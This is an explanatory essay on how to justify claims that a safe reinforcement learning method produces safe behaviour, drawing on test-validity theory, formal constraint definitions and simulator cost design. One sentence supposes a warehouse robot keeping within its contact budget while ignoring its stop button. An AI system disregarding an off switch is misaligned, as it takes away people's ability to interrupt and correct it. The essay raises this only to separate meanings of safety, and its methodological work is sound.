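# What evidence would justify the claim that a reinforcement learning method produces safe behavior

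## What the claim says and how measurements can support it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the program avoid harm while it pursues the reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists robots that work beside people, self-driving cars and recommender systems as settings where this matters, and notes that most applications of reinforcement learning so far are simulations. A typical paper introduces a training method, shows that the agents it trained kept a cost score under a limit in a simulator, and concludes that "our method learns safe policies". That conclusion goes well beyond the measurement, and how far beyond depends on what "method", "safe" and "policies" mean.

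A simulated warehouse robot can serve as an invented example. At every time step, the robot's software (the agent) receives a description of its situation and picks an action, such as turning left or braking. The simulator responds with a new situation and a reward, say one point for each parcel delivered. The rule that picks an action in each situation is the policy, which in current work is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, here a simulated ten-minute shift, and the return is the total reward in an episode. Training involves running many episodes and adjusting the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. To account for safety, the simulator's designers add another number, the cost, say one point for each time step in which the robot touches a person.

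### A policy, a method or a system

Suppose researchers train this robot five times, each from a different random starting point, test each resulting policy for 100 episodes, and find an average cost of 8 per episode against a limit of 10.

On the most modest reading, their claim is that one particular policy, a trained network with its weights fixed, behaves safely. The 100 test episodes of that policy are direct evidence for this, and more episodes would make the evidence more precise. A method, though, is a training procedure, and it yields a different policy each time someone runs it because the initial network and the experience it learns from vary by chance. A claim about the method also covers policies from training runs that nobody has carried out yet. For that claim, the researchers have five observations, one per training run, rather than 500, because the same chance events in training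 affect all 100 episodes from a run. The claim about the policy is enough for someone who plans to download the finished network, but someone who plans to retrain the robot for her own warehouse needs the claim about the method.

Besides the policy, a deployed system includes cameras, motors, perhaps software that overrides some of the policy's actions, and people who may not know to keep clear. A hard speed limiter can make an unsafe policy tolerable, while a half-second camera lag can cause dangerous behavior even from a policy that is safe without the lag. Simulator results for the policy alone are therefore relevant to a claim about the system, but they neither establish nor refute it.

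### The cost budget

Researchers often give "safe" a formal meaning through the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop just described: a set of situations (states), a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit, the cost budget. With a single cost and a budget d, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

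maximize J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each time step, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In an episode of fixed length with γ = 1, the sums are plain totals. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

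The constraint applies to an average, so a feasible policy may far exceed d in some episodes. Other formal definitions of safety treat those episodes differently. Someone must also choose the value of d, since the mathematics does not determine it. Gu and colleagues point out that too loose a cost function may leave the agent unsafe, while setting d to zero may hurt its task performance.

A common way to train under a budget is to use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ ≥ 0 that turns the constraint into a penalty, so that training maximizes J(π) − λ(C(π) − d). The procedure raises λ when average cost exceeds d, which makes cost count more against reward, and lowers λ when average cost falls below d. If training settles, the policy's average cost ends at or below d.

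### From a cost score to safe behavior

Psychologists have worked for seventy years on a similar problem, which is how to tell whether a test score measures a property such as intelligence or anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the problem its lasting formulation. A construct is the property that someone intends to measure. The question of construct validity is whether the score reflects that property, and it arises whenever no single observable outcome fully defines the property.

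They describe a hypothetical test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating. It doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat over a failed exam. The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If X measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with the loss of mental efficiency under electric shock. In the example they do, at 0.45 and 0.55. If X measured ambition, its scores should correlate with social class and vocational aims, but they barely do.

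The statement "average cost was 8 against a limit of 10" requires only that the average was calculated correctly and reported honestly. Concluding from it that "the robot behaves safely" means interpreting low cost as evidence of safety, when it could have other explanations. The robot may touch few people because it hardly moves, or because the simulated people always step aside.

To address rival explanations of this sort, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for both convergent and discriminant evidence, presented in a table of correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same property, such as a low cost score and few dangerous moments identified by people watching recordings of the robot. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not merely reflect some other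 property, such as inactivity or general driving skill.

Cronbach and Meehl cite a point about coaching from the earlier test theorist Gulliksen that also applies to reinforcement learning. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and their schoolwork improves too, the test still measures intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, it is a poor measure. A policy trained under a cost budget has been coached intensively on the same score that later serves as evidence. A low score after such training is still evidence, but weaker evidence than the same score from an agent that never trained on it.

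*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines the scope of validity theory broadly enough to cover machines, although the theory was developed for tests taken by people. It treats a score as any summary of consistent behavior, including behavior in realistic simulations, and allows scores to describe objects and institutions as well as persons. Messick holds that validity is a property of the meaning people attach to a score, not of the test itself. He names two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the measurement is too narrow, as when a cost function counts contact with people but ignores the parcels that the robot drops on them. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the property being measured affects the score. One form of this is what Messick calls irrelevant easiness, as when simulated people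 step aside and the robot scores well for reasons unrelated to its own caution.

### Four inferences

Under this broad form of validity theory, almost any fact about a test might be relevant, so researchers are free to collect whatever is easiest. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, compared this to a pilot who is completely lost but making excellent time. He recommends that researchers first state what the scores should mean and how they will be used. They then list the inferences that lead from the scores to that conclusion, identify the assumptions behind each inference, and test them, with most effort on the doubtful ones. Safety engineers produce a related document, called a safety case. Kane expects problems to come more from the assumptions than from the logic, and most of all from unstated assumptions.

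Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, lists four types of inference in the mature version of this approach: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, apply the same four to simulators that test doctors and nurses. The difficulty there is similar to the robot's, because educators usually measure a trainee's performance in the simulator to learn how she would perform in real life.

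The scoring inference goes from what the agent did to a safety score. In the warehouse, it assumes that the simulator adds a point whenever the robot touches a person, and that touching people is the harm worth counting. The inference fails if the simulator checks for contact too rarely to catch quick collisions. It also fails if a brush against a sleeve and a crushed foot both count as one point, or if the robot can park across a fire exit without adding any points. Further tests using the same score would not reveal these faults.

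The next inference is from the observed runs to all runs under the same test conditions. The researchers observed five policies and 500 episodes, but they make a claim about how the method behaves in this simulator in general. Too few training runs would undermine that inference. So would leaving out a sixth run that "failed to converge", or choosing among saved versions of each network by their test costs, without reporting it. The tests could also miss rare disasters, because an event that happens once in 2,000 shifts will probably not occur in 500.

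Kane calls this step "generalization". In his example, a tester reports that John got 60 on the placement test without adding that he took it on May 6 in auditorium B and that Professor Jones marked it, because the tester treats the day, the room and the marker as interchangeable with others. In reinforcement learning, the same word commonly refers to performance in environments where the agent did not train, so a paper that reports "good generalization" for the robot probably means that it coped with new warehouses. A reader who knows Kane's usage would think the result would hold over more shifts in the same warehouse. "Sampling inference" is a safer name for the step because the uncertainty comes from sampling.

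Kane himself doubted that a sharp line divides generalization from extrapolation, since testers hardly ever draw a random sample from the whole range of situations they care about. The line is easier to draw in a simulator, because the program that generates floor plans and starting positions defines a population that researchers can sample at random. Applying the test results to a new floor plan from the same program is therefore generalization, even if the robot has never encountered that plan, while applying them to a brick warehouse in Rotterdam is extrapolation.

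Extrapolation is that longer step, from the test conditions to other environments and to real use. According to Kane, it depends on a relationship between the two kinds of situation, such as an overlap in the processes at work in both. It therefore matters why the robot's cost was low. A policy that brakes when it detects a person may also do so elsewhere, but one that has learned which aisles the simulated people never enter will lose its advantage in a building where people move differently. Wet floors could make either policy fail by lengthening the stopping distance. Running a million more episodes in the original simulator would nearly eliminate the sampling error but would not make the extrapolation any less doubtful.

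The decision inference goes from a conclusion about behavior to an action, such as publishing the claim or deploying the robot. Suppose the earlier inferences hold, and the robot in a real warehouse would spend an average of eight time steps per shift in contact with people. That is within the budget of 10, but it doesn't by itself justify deploying the robot. Like the pass mark in a placement test, the budget needs its own defense, which must address what a contact does to a person, what the alternative to the robot would do, and who has agreed to bear the risk.

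Cook and Hatala draw a medical parallel with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but it is no longer widely recommended for screening because antigen levels are often high in men without cancer, and because the test leads to needless biopsies and detects cancers whose treatment often does not help. It is still useful for monitoring a cancer that doctors have already diagnosed and treated. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) states the general rule that support for an interpretation does not extend to a use based on it, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily refute the interpretation. A simulator is least informative about the decision step, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to this framework for medical educators, ranks as the most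 important of the four.

How much evidence each step needs depends on how ambitious the claim is, as Kane also says. "These five policies averaged less than 10 in this simulator" needs hardly any argument. "The method yields policies that average less than 10 in this simulator" mainly needs a good sampling inference. The claim that the method learns safe policies, with no mention of the simulator, also needs support for scoring and extrapolation. Deployment calls for more evidence than publication, since an error in a paper usually does less harm than an unsafe forklift.

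An assessment that examines each inference separately can find stronger support for some than for others. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* evaluates a checklist for people who are learning to set up a surgical robot. Yes-or-no items with written definitions support the scoring inference, and agreement between independent, blinded raters supports generalization. Extrapolation has partial support, because the assessment used a working surgical robot and the scores agreed modestly with another measure of skill. The decision inference has the weakest support, since the evidence justifies using the checklist to help trainees improve, but not yet to accredit them. A paper on safe reinforcement learning could report its results in the same form.

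### Truth and evidence

Some theorists reject the idea that validity is a matter of argument. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition doesn't depend on evidence, so a test could be valid even if nobody has shown that it is, or invalid even if every study supports its validity.

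Borsboom and Markus (2013), in *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, give the example of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. They had strong evidence for their measurements of it at the time. If validity depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation, as Kane holds, then those measurements would seem to have been valid, even though phlogiston does not exist. The same problem could arise with robots. If a widely used simulator failed to register contacts above a certain speed, every laboratory that used it could record few contacts, and the findings could agree across training runs and methods, even though the conclusion that the robots seldom hit people was false.

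Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, object to the decision step as well. They separate three questions: whether a test measures what it should (truth), whether there are sufficient grounds to think so (evidence), and whether people ought to use it (ethics). They see no way to combine the answers into one verdict, because excellent measurement does not make up for a bad use, and using a bad measurement for a good cause does not improve it.

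A defender of Kane can answer that researchers can judge whether such a claim is true only from evidence. His kind of argument ends in a provisional judgment. The chemists had good grounds for theirs but were wrong, and later evidence changed it. Even if we reserve the word "valid" for true claims, as Borsboom and colleagues do, we still need something like Kane's procedure to decide which claims to believe. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, finds the positions compatible to the extent that someone who follows Kane may adopt "the attribute causes the scores" as the interpretation to test. The worry about adding up unlike things is also much weaker if researchers keep the four inferences separate instead of averaging them.

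The objection still has practical value for reinforcement learning. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how an attribute produces scores, rather than how measures correlate. That is hard to do with anxiety, because nobody can observe how it produces an answer on a questionnaire. With a simulator, a researcher can read the code that assigns the cost, stage a high-speed collision, and see whether a point is recorded. An afternoon of such checks would reveal the hypothetical fault in the contact detector, which would go undetected however many studies agreed.

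Their other condition, that the attribute must exist, is harder to apply. The expected cost of a policy in a fixed simulator exists as a number whether or not anyone estimates it, but it is much less clear that "safe behavior" names one property of a policy. The same network may be harmless in one building and dangerous in the next, which suggests that safety is a property of a policy together with where and how it is used. People also mean different things by "safety". Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the other that it does not.

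## Deciding what "safe" means

Reinforcement learning researchers also disagree about what "safe" means. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "safe RL" "heavily overloaded" and find four meanings in the literature: the policy performs well across varied conditions, the policy respects stated constraints, the agent's objective matches what its designers want, or people can interrupt the agent. They consider an off switch mandatory in real applications but do not think it makes an agent safe by itself. The warehouse robot could satisfy one meaning and fail another, for instance by keeping within its contact budget while ignoring the stop button.

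Most papers define "safe" as satisfying a constraint, but the limit could apply to an average over episodes, the share of bad episodes, every episode, or every moment.

### Five formal definitions

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write the constraint, including four of the five described here. The remaining one, CVaR, comes from the study of financial risk.

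Let X be the total cost of one episode, which varies by chance from one episode to the next. The CMDP limits the average of X:

E[X] ≤ d

This is the most common definition, largely because it is convenient. Cost adds up over time just as reward does, so the Lagrange multiplier method can combine the two into a single reward. That is a good reason for engineers to like the definition, but it doesn't show whether averaging is appropriate for the harm in question.

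A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes occur:

P(X > d) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05, at most one episode in twenty may exceed the budget. A common variant replaces the budget with a set of unsafe states, such as "the robot is pressing against a person", and limits the probability that the robot enters any of them during an episode. Wachi and colleagues note that this version is hard to optimize directly, so most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. A chance constraint also ignores the size of a violation. With a budget of 25, an episode that totals 26 counts the same as one that totals 26,000.

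Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes size into account by averaging the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du ≤ d

Here q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes exceed, so the worst tenth of episodes have costs above q(0.1). With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, the result is the average of the ten highest costs.

A stricter definition requires every episode to stay within the budget, apart from events of probability zero, which mathematicians express by saying that the constraint holds "almost surely":

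P(X ≤ d) = 1

The limit can also apply to each time step instead of the episode's total:

P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 for every step t

A speed limit is one example. The threshold ξ may change over time, as speed limits do along a road. Wachi and colleagues also describe a weaker version that limits only each step's average cost across episodes. It allows a serious violation at step 300 as long as few episodes contain one.

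An almost-sure limit on a total is equivalent to a limit on each step if the step limit adjusts for what has already been used. Suppose a robot must stay within 25 points on every shift and has already used 20. It will stay within the total if no later step uses more than the remaining budget, which is now 5 and shrinks as the robot uses it. Wachi and colleagues prove the general form, in which the remaining budget η starts at the total limit d and follows η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t)/γ, where c_t is the amount used at step t and γ is the discount factor. This is useful in practice because a robot can check its remaining budget at every step but cannot observe an average over episodes it has not yet run.

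### Which definitions imply which

With non-negative costs and the same budget d throughout, the definitions that concern an episode's total are related as follows:

P(X ≤ d) = 1 ⟹ CVaR_α(X) ≤ d ⟹ E[X] ≤ d and P(X > d) ≤ α

If no episode's cost exceeds d, the average of the worst episodes cannot exceed it either. With α = 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. This average cannot be lower than the average over all episodes, so a CVaR within d keeps the mean within d. It also keeps the share of episodes that exceed d to at most 10%, because if more than a tenth exceeded d, all of the worst tenth would, and so would their average.

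None of these implications holds in reverse. A mean within d gives only a weak bound on bad episodes, known as Markov's inequality:

P(X ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k

For d = 25 and k = 4, at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, since a larger share would push the mean above 25 even if all other episodes had a cost of 0. The share can be exactly a quarter, as when 75 episodes have a cost of 0 and 25 have a cost of 100, which gives a mean of 25. A chance constraint doesn't limit the mean, because the few episodes it allows over budget can have arbitrarily high costs.

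A limit on the mean cost can guarantee a low probability of violation if the cost counts unsafe steps and the limit, or budget, is far below 1. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 ensures that at most 5% of episodes contain any. A budget of 25 guarantees only that the probability is at most 25, which is true of every probability. A small budget can also reject good policies. A robot that enters an unsafe state in 1% of episodes and stays there for 100 steps has an expected count of 1, twenty times the budget of 0.05, although 99% of its episodes have no unsafe steps. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, also point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that constraining the expected cost is not equivalent to constraining the probability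 of violation.

The choice of definition matters only when the budget allows some cost. Costs are never negative, so if their mean is zero, practically every episode has zero cost, and the CVaR, the share of violations and the cost of every step are zero as well. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to express the requirement that an agent never enter an unsafe state as an expected-cost constraint, which standard algorithms can handle.

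For example, suppose the budget is 25 and each time step of contact with a person adds one point of cost. Policy A has a cost of 0 in 90 test episodes and 100 in another 10. Policy B has a cost of 20 in all 100 of its episodes. Assume that these episodes represent each policy's long-run behavior exactly, so there is no sampling error.

| Definition | Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
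| Expected cumulative cost | Mean at most 25 | 10, met | 20, met |
| Probability of violation | At most 10% of episodes over 25 | 10%, just met | 0%, met |
| CVaR | Worst 10% average at most 25 | 100, not met | 20, met |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | Every episode at most 25 | Worst is 100, not met | Worst is 20, met |
| Constraint at every step | No contact at any step | Not met | Not met |

Policy A is safer than policy B when judged by mean cost, which is half of B's, or by the share of episodes without any contact, which is 90% for A and zero for B. B is safer when judged by CVaR, because A's is five times B's. A paper could therefore rank either policy as safer, with accurate numbers, by choosing the definition after seeing the results.

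Whether A passes also depends on each constraint's parameters. If the chance constraint allowed only 5% of episodes over budget, A would fail it. Averaging A's worst 20% of episodes instead of its worst 10% lowers the CVaR from 100 to 50, and averaging the worst 40% gives exactly 25, which would pass. Whether A meets a constraint at every step depends on how the cost is spread within an episode. If the cost measured the force of contact on a scale from 0 to 1, A's 100 points could be 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps or 1 at each of 100 steps. A limit of 0.2 per step would permit the light, continuous pressure and forbid the hard contact.

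### When the cost occurs

The formal CMDP usually discounts cost. With γ = 0.99, a point of cost at step 1,000 has a weight of γ^1000, or about 0.00004. If the robot is in contact with someone for the whole second half of a 1,000-step shift, the undiscounted cost is 500, but the discounted cost is about 0.65, well below a budget of 25. Thirty steps of contact at the start of the shift, with none afterward, have a discounted cost of about 26, which exceeds the budget.

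For a task of fixed length, the undiscounted total is normally the better measure of harm, because a person whom the robot hits in the ninth minute of a ten-minute shift is hurt as much as one whom it hits in the first. Discounting is useful for other tasks. It keeps the total finite when a task has no end, and it gives the right expected total if each step has a 1% chance of being the last.

Papers often define safety with one kind of total cost, discounted or undiscounted, and test it with the other. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods, defines its constraint with discounted cost and requires it to hold from every starting state. It tests with undiscounted cost, averaged over 128 episodes. Undiscounted cost is easier to interpret, and it can never be lower than discounted cost for the same episodes.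 Averaging over starting states is more of a concern, because a policy that exceeds the budget from a few of them can still pass.

Any total also depends on episode length. A robot that touches people for 10 steps and then tips over at step 50 has a lower total than one that works all 1,000 steps with 20 steps of contact, even though the first robot's rate of contact is ten times as high. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list a constraint on the average cost per step, which avoids this problem when episode lengths vary.

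A separate question is whether the constraint applies while the agent is learning or only to the finished policy. Many methods promise safety only once training has converged. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require more. If πₙ is the policy that the agent uses in training episode n, its expected cost must satisfy

E[X | πₙ] ≤ d for every n

That protects people on average while a real robot is learning, but a single training episode may still exceed the budget. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter goal of no violation at any step, in training or afterward.

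Both groups need strong assumptions. An agent with no information about its environment cannot identify a safe first action. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that would be safe in every environment consistent with that model. The 2023 method reaches its goal with high probability, provided that the agent can estimate its own uncertainty and call an emergency stop whenever no available action seems safe enough. If a technician has to return a real robot to its starting point after a stop, that costs money.

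Safety during training does not guarantee a safe final policy, and unsafe training does not rule one out. A method that crashes thousands of times in a simulator harms nobody and may still produce a careful policy. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data without any interaction, cannot cause accidents during training, but its final policy may cause them later. A safe training process could also produce an unsafe policy if an emergency stop prevented accidents during training and the deployed robot has no such stop. Wagner and colleagues say that they judge only the policy meant for deployment and assume that training happens where violations are contained. Other researchers should be equally explicit, because a claim about training needs the complete training log, while a claim about the final policy needs new test episodes.

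### What papers count as safe

In experiments, safety means whatever the researchers measure. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its mean episode cost is below 25, and they acknowledge that they leave other formulations unexplored. They apply this threshold to tasks whose costs are calculated in very different ways. In some, the robot incurs one point for each step in which it collides with an obstacle or exceeds a speed limit. In another, it must crouch under an imaginary low ceiling, and the cost grows smoothly with its height above that ceiling. A cost of 25 therefore represents different amounts of danger in different tasks, and nobody has shown that the amount is acceptable in any of them.

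Wagner and colleagues reject cost budgets above zero for safety-critical tasks because they consider no amount of catastrophic failure acceptable. They report a "safety probability", the fraction of episodes with zero cost. On one navigation task, Point Goal, their method had a mean cost of 18, which would count as safe under a limit of 25, but only 68% of its episodes had zero cost. The other 32% therefore had a mean cost of about 56.

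They also raised the limit from 0 to 15 to test how a positive budget affects competing methods. On easier tasks, the policies violated the constraint more often without earning much more reward. On harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. This supports the view that the budget is often just a training setting, unconnected to any level of harm that anyone has judged tolerable.

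With a budget of zero, the Lagrange multiplier can rise but not fall, because cost is never negative. Lagrangian methods therefore tend to end up too cautious or, if the multiplier starts too low, unsafe. No method that Wagner and colleagues tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Their stated requirement is zero violations, but they measured how often violations happen, so their evidence supports a claim about frequency.

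Medicine has established definitions of safety that were developed independently of reinforcement learning. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes, and judged them by clinical measures instead of the cost function used in training. One measure is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter. This measure alone doesn't distinguish a reading of 69 from a life-threatening 40, so a patient could be in range 95% of the time and spend the other 72 minutes of each day dangerously low.

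The authors therefore add a measure of how much glucose fluctuates and a risk index, which is the average over time of

r = 10 f(G)², with f(G) = 1.509 ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

where G is the glucose reading. The risk is zero at about 112, just under 8 at both 70 and 180, and about 36 at 40. A drop of 42 points below the ideal thus counts as much as a rise of 68 points above it, which reflects the greater immediate danger of low glucose. Unlike the 25 points in CRAX, these numbers have a meaning outside the simulator.

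Another approach is to hide the safety measure from the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) does this in a set of small two-dimensional test environments. The agent trains on a reward, while the researchers evaluate it with a hidden performance function that expresses what they want. In the warehouse, the reward might count deliveries, while the hidden function also subtracts points for broken parcels. This corresponds to the third meaning in Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's list, a match between the agent's objective and the real one. It also avoids the coaching problem that Cronbach and Meehl discussed, as long as nobody uses the hidden score to tune the method.

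In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) objected that small hand-made environments of this kind may reward solutions that work nowhere else. Their alternative generates levels automatically and defines safety as the absence of unnecessary side effects. Each level is a grid based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places and removing unwanted red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

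To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run a copy of the level without the agent for the same length of time. They then let both versions continue for 1,000 steps and compare where green cells tend to be. The score is an earth-mover distance, the least effort needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a living cell by one square adds about 0.2, and creating or destroying one adds 1. They say the score should be used only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells specifically instead of avoiding side effects in general. Their baseline agents, trained on reward alone, completed the tasks well but caused large side effects.

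Comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent is reasonable, but it counts any difference the agent makes as harm. An agent that does nothing therefore gets a perfect score, and a robot that stops a leak scores worse than one that lets the warehouse flood, because the warehouse would have flooded without the robot.

| Source | What the authors measure | What counts as safe |
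|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues | Undiscounted cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes | An average below 25 |
| Wagner and colleagues | Fraction of episodes with zero cost | The higher the better, ideally 100% |
| Kwon and colleagues | Time in the clinical glucose range, risk index and glucose variability | For example, over 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5 |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | A performance function hidden from the agent | A high score on the hidden function |
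| Wainwright and Eckersley | Difference from what would have happened without the agent | The smaller the better |

### No worse than the current policy

Someone who already has a working policy may use "safe" for a change that will not make things worse. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), describe an algorithm that proposes new policies from a batch of existing data. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an error probability δ, and the algorithm guarantees that

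P(it returns a policy with performance below ρ₋) ≤ δ

If ρ₋ is the performance of the current policy, the guarantee means that a new policy is unlikely to perform worse. An algorithm without enough evidence for any candidate can meet the guarantee by keeping the current policy.

The probability δ describes how often the procedure chooses a bad policy because its data were misleading, while the ε in a chance constraint describes how often a given policy has a bad episode. A complete statement may need both, as in "we are 95% confident that at most 1% of shifts exceed the budget".

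The guarantee weakens when users apply the algorithm repeatedly. The original paper gave 2δ as the limit on the probability of an error over k rounds of improvement, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to min{1, kδ}. With δ = 0.05, the limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. Keeping the limit at 5% over 20 rounds requires a δ of 0.0025 per round, which takes more data. In Mestres and colleagues' guarantee of safety throughout training, the allowance for error also grows in proportion to the number of policy updates.

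This definition suits a hospital or a website that already has an acceptable policy in use, since it doesn't require anyone to quantify tolerable harm. It helps little if the current policy is dangerous or there isn't one. "Performance" here means average return, so a new policy could deliver more parcels, injure more people and still satisfy the guarantee, unless the return includes a large enough penalty for injuries.

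### Choosing a definition

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a formulation according to the level of safety the problem requires, and warn that almost-sure constraints usually reduce reward. One has to examine the harm itself to know what level of safety a problem requires.

It matters who bears the harm, because an average allows a benefit to one person to offset an injury to another. Eight steps of contact per shift could mean brief contact with eight people, or eight steps with the one packer whose table stands at the end of the aisle. An average of 80% time in range across diabetes patients could include one patient at 40%. If identifiable people bear the risk, the constraint should hold for each of them, or at least for each group. An average is easier to defend for wear on the motors, because the owner who pays for the bad shifts also gains from the good ones.

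Some harms accumulate, such as wear, noise exposure and energy use, so it makes sense to limit their total. But limiting the average total may not be enough. A robot that uses 80% of its battery per shift on average may need 120% in one shift out of ten, and then it stops before finishing. Wagner and colleagues consider an expected-cost constraint appropriate for a robot that must finish its mission before the battery runs out, but an almost-sure or chance constraint on the total would fit this case better. Injuries do not add up in the same way, since no number of light brushes against a sleeve amounts to a crushed foot. Even if the crushed foot is given a cost of 1,000, a limit on average cost still treats it as equivalent to some number of brushes.

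For some tasks, a single violation is intolerable. In their paper on safe exploration, Wachi and colleagues mention Mars rovers, for which one violation may end the mission, so satisfying a constraint on average is not enough. The most direct way to express this requirement is a constraint at every step. In a real warehouse, however, no controller can reduce the probability of a serious collision to zero, because people slip and sensors fail. A chance constraint with a very small ε is then more realistic, provided that it specifies the period it covers. If a robot has a serious collision in 1% of its ten-minute shifts, and the shifts are independent, the probability of at least one in an eight-hour day is 38%.

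A task may involve several kinds of harm and need a separate constraint for each. For the warehouse robot, these could be a limit on average motor wear, a daily limit on contact with each worker, and a very low limit on the probability of any collision forceful enough to injure someone. Researchers who constrain only the average cost during training can still report the share of episodes over budget, the CVaR and the worst episode, since they can calculate all three from the same list of episode costs without further experiments.

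## Checking that the cost score records the harm

The formal definitions of safety all take the cost as given. If a simulator fails to record half of a robot's collisions, those collisions won't count toward a limit on average cost or a limit on the cost of each step. The scoring inference, from what the agent did to a safety score, therefore needs separate evidence.

### How the simulators assign cost

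Many experiments in safe reinforcement learning use one of two related sets of simulated tasks. The older is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes its three robots: a simple robot called Point, which turns and moves on a flat surface, a wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Depending on the task, the robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places.

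The simulator surrounds the robot with things to avoid and rearranges them at the start of every episode. Vases are small, fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles, and "gremlins" are objects that move around. Hazards are circles on the ground that mark dangerous areas. They have no physical effect, so a robot can drive through one and the only consequence is a higher cost score.

By default, a time step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used one combined signal in their experiments, so a robot that hit a gremlin while standing in a hazard still received a cost of only 1 for that step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its total cost can range from 0 to 1,000, and a limit of 25 allows the robot to be unsafe for an average of 2.5% of steps.

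*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended these tasks. The additions include running robots, such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, which earn reward for moving fast but incur one unit of cost for each step above a speed limit. In another task, a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball, and a step incurs a cost of 1 if a certain finger joint bends more than 10 degrees either way, although the joint can physically bend 20.

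### What one unit of cost represents

In most of these tasks, the score adds 1 for each time step of violation, so it measures how long violations last but reflects little of how bad they are. A one-step graze and a one-step collision at full speed both add 1. A robot that leans gently on a pillar for 30 steps exceeds the budget of 25, while a robot that rams 20 pillars for one step each stays within it. Crossing a hazard circle at twice the speed roughly halves the score, because the robot spends about half as many steps inside.

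Whether counting steps makes sense depends on the danger. If a circle represents a patch of radiation, the count is reasonable because the dose grows with time. If it represents an open stairwell, the first step inside is a disaster and the next 24 add no further harm. Ray and colleagues say their tasks are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but don't simulate them exactly, and they don't specify what a circle represents. They state that equal total costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk, but they don't test this.

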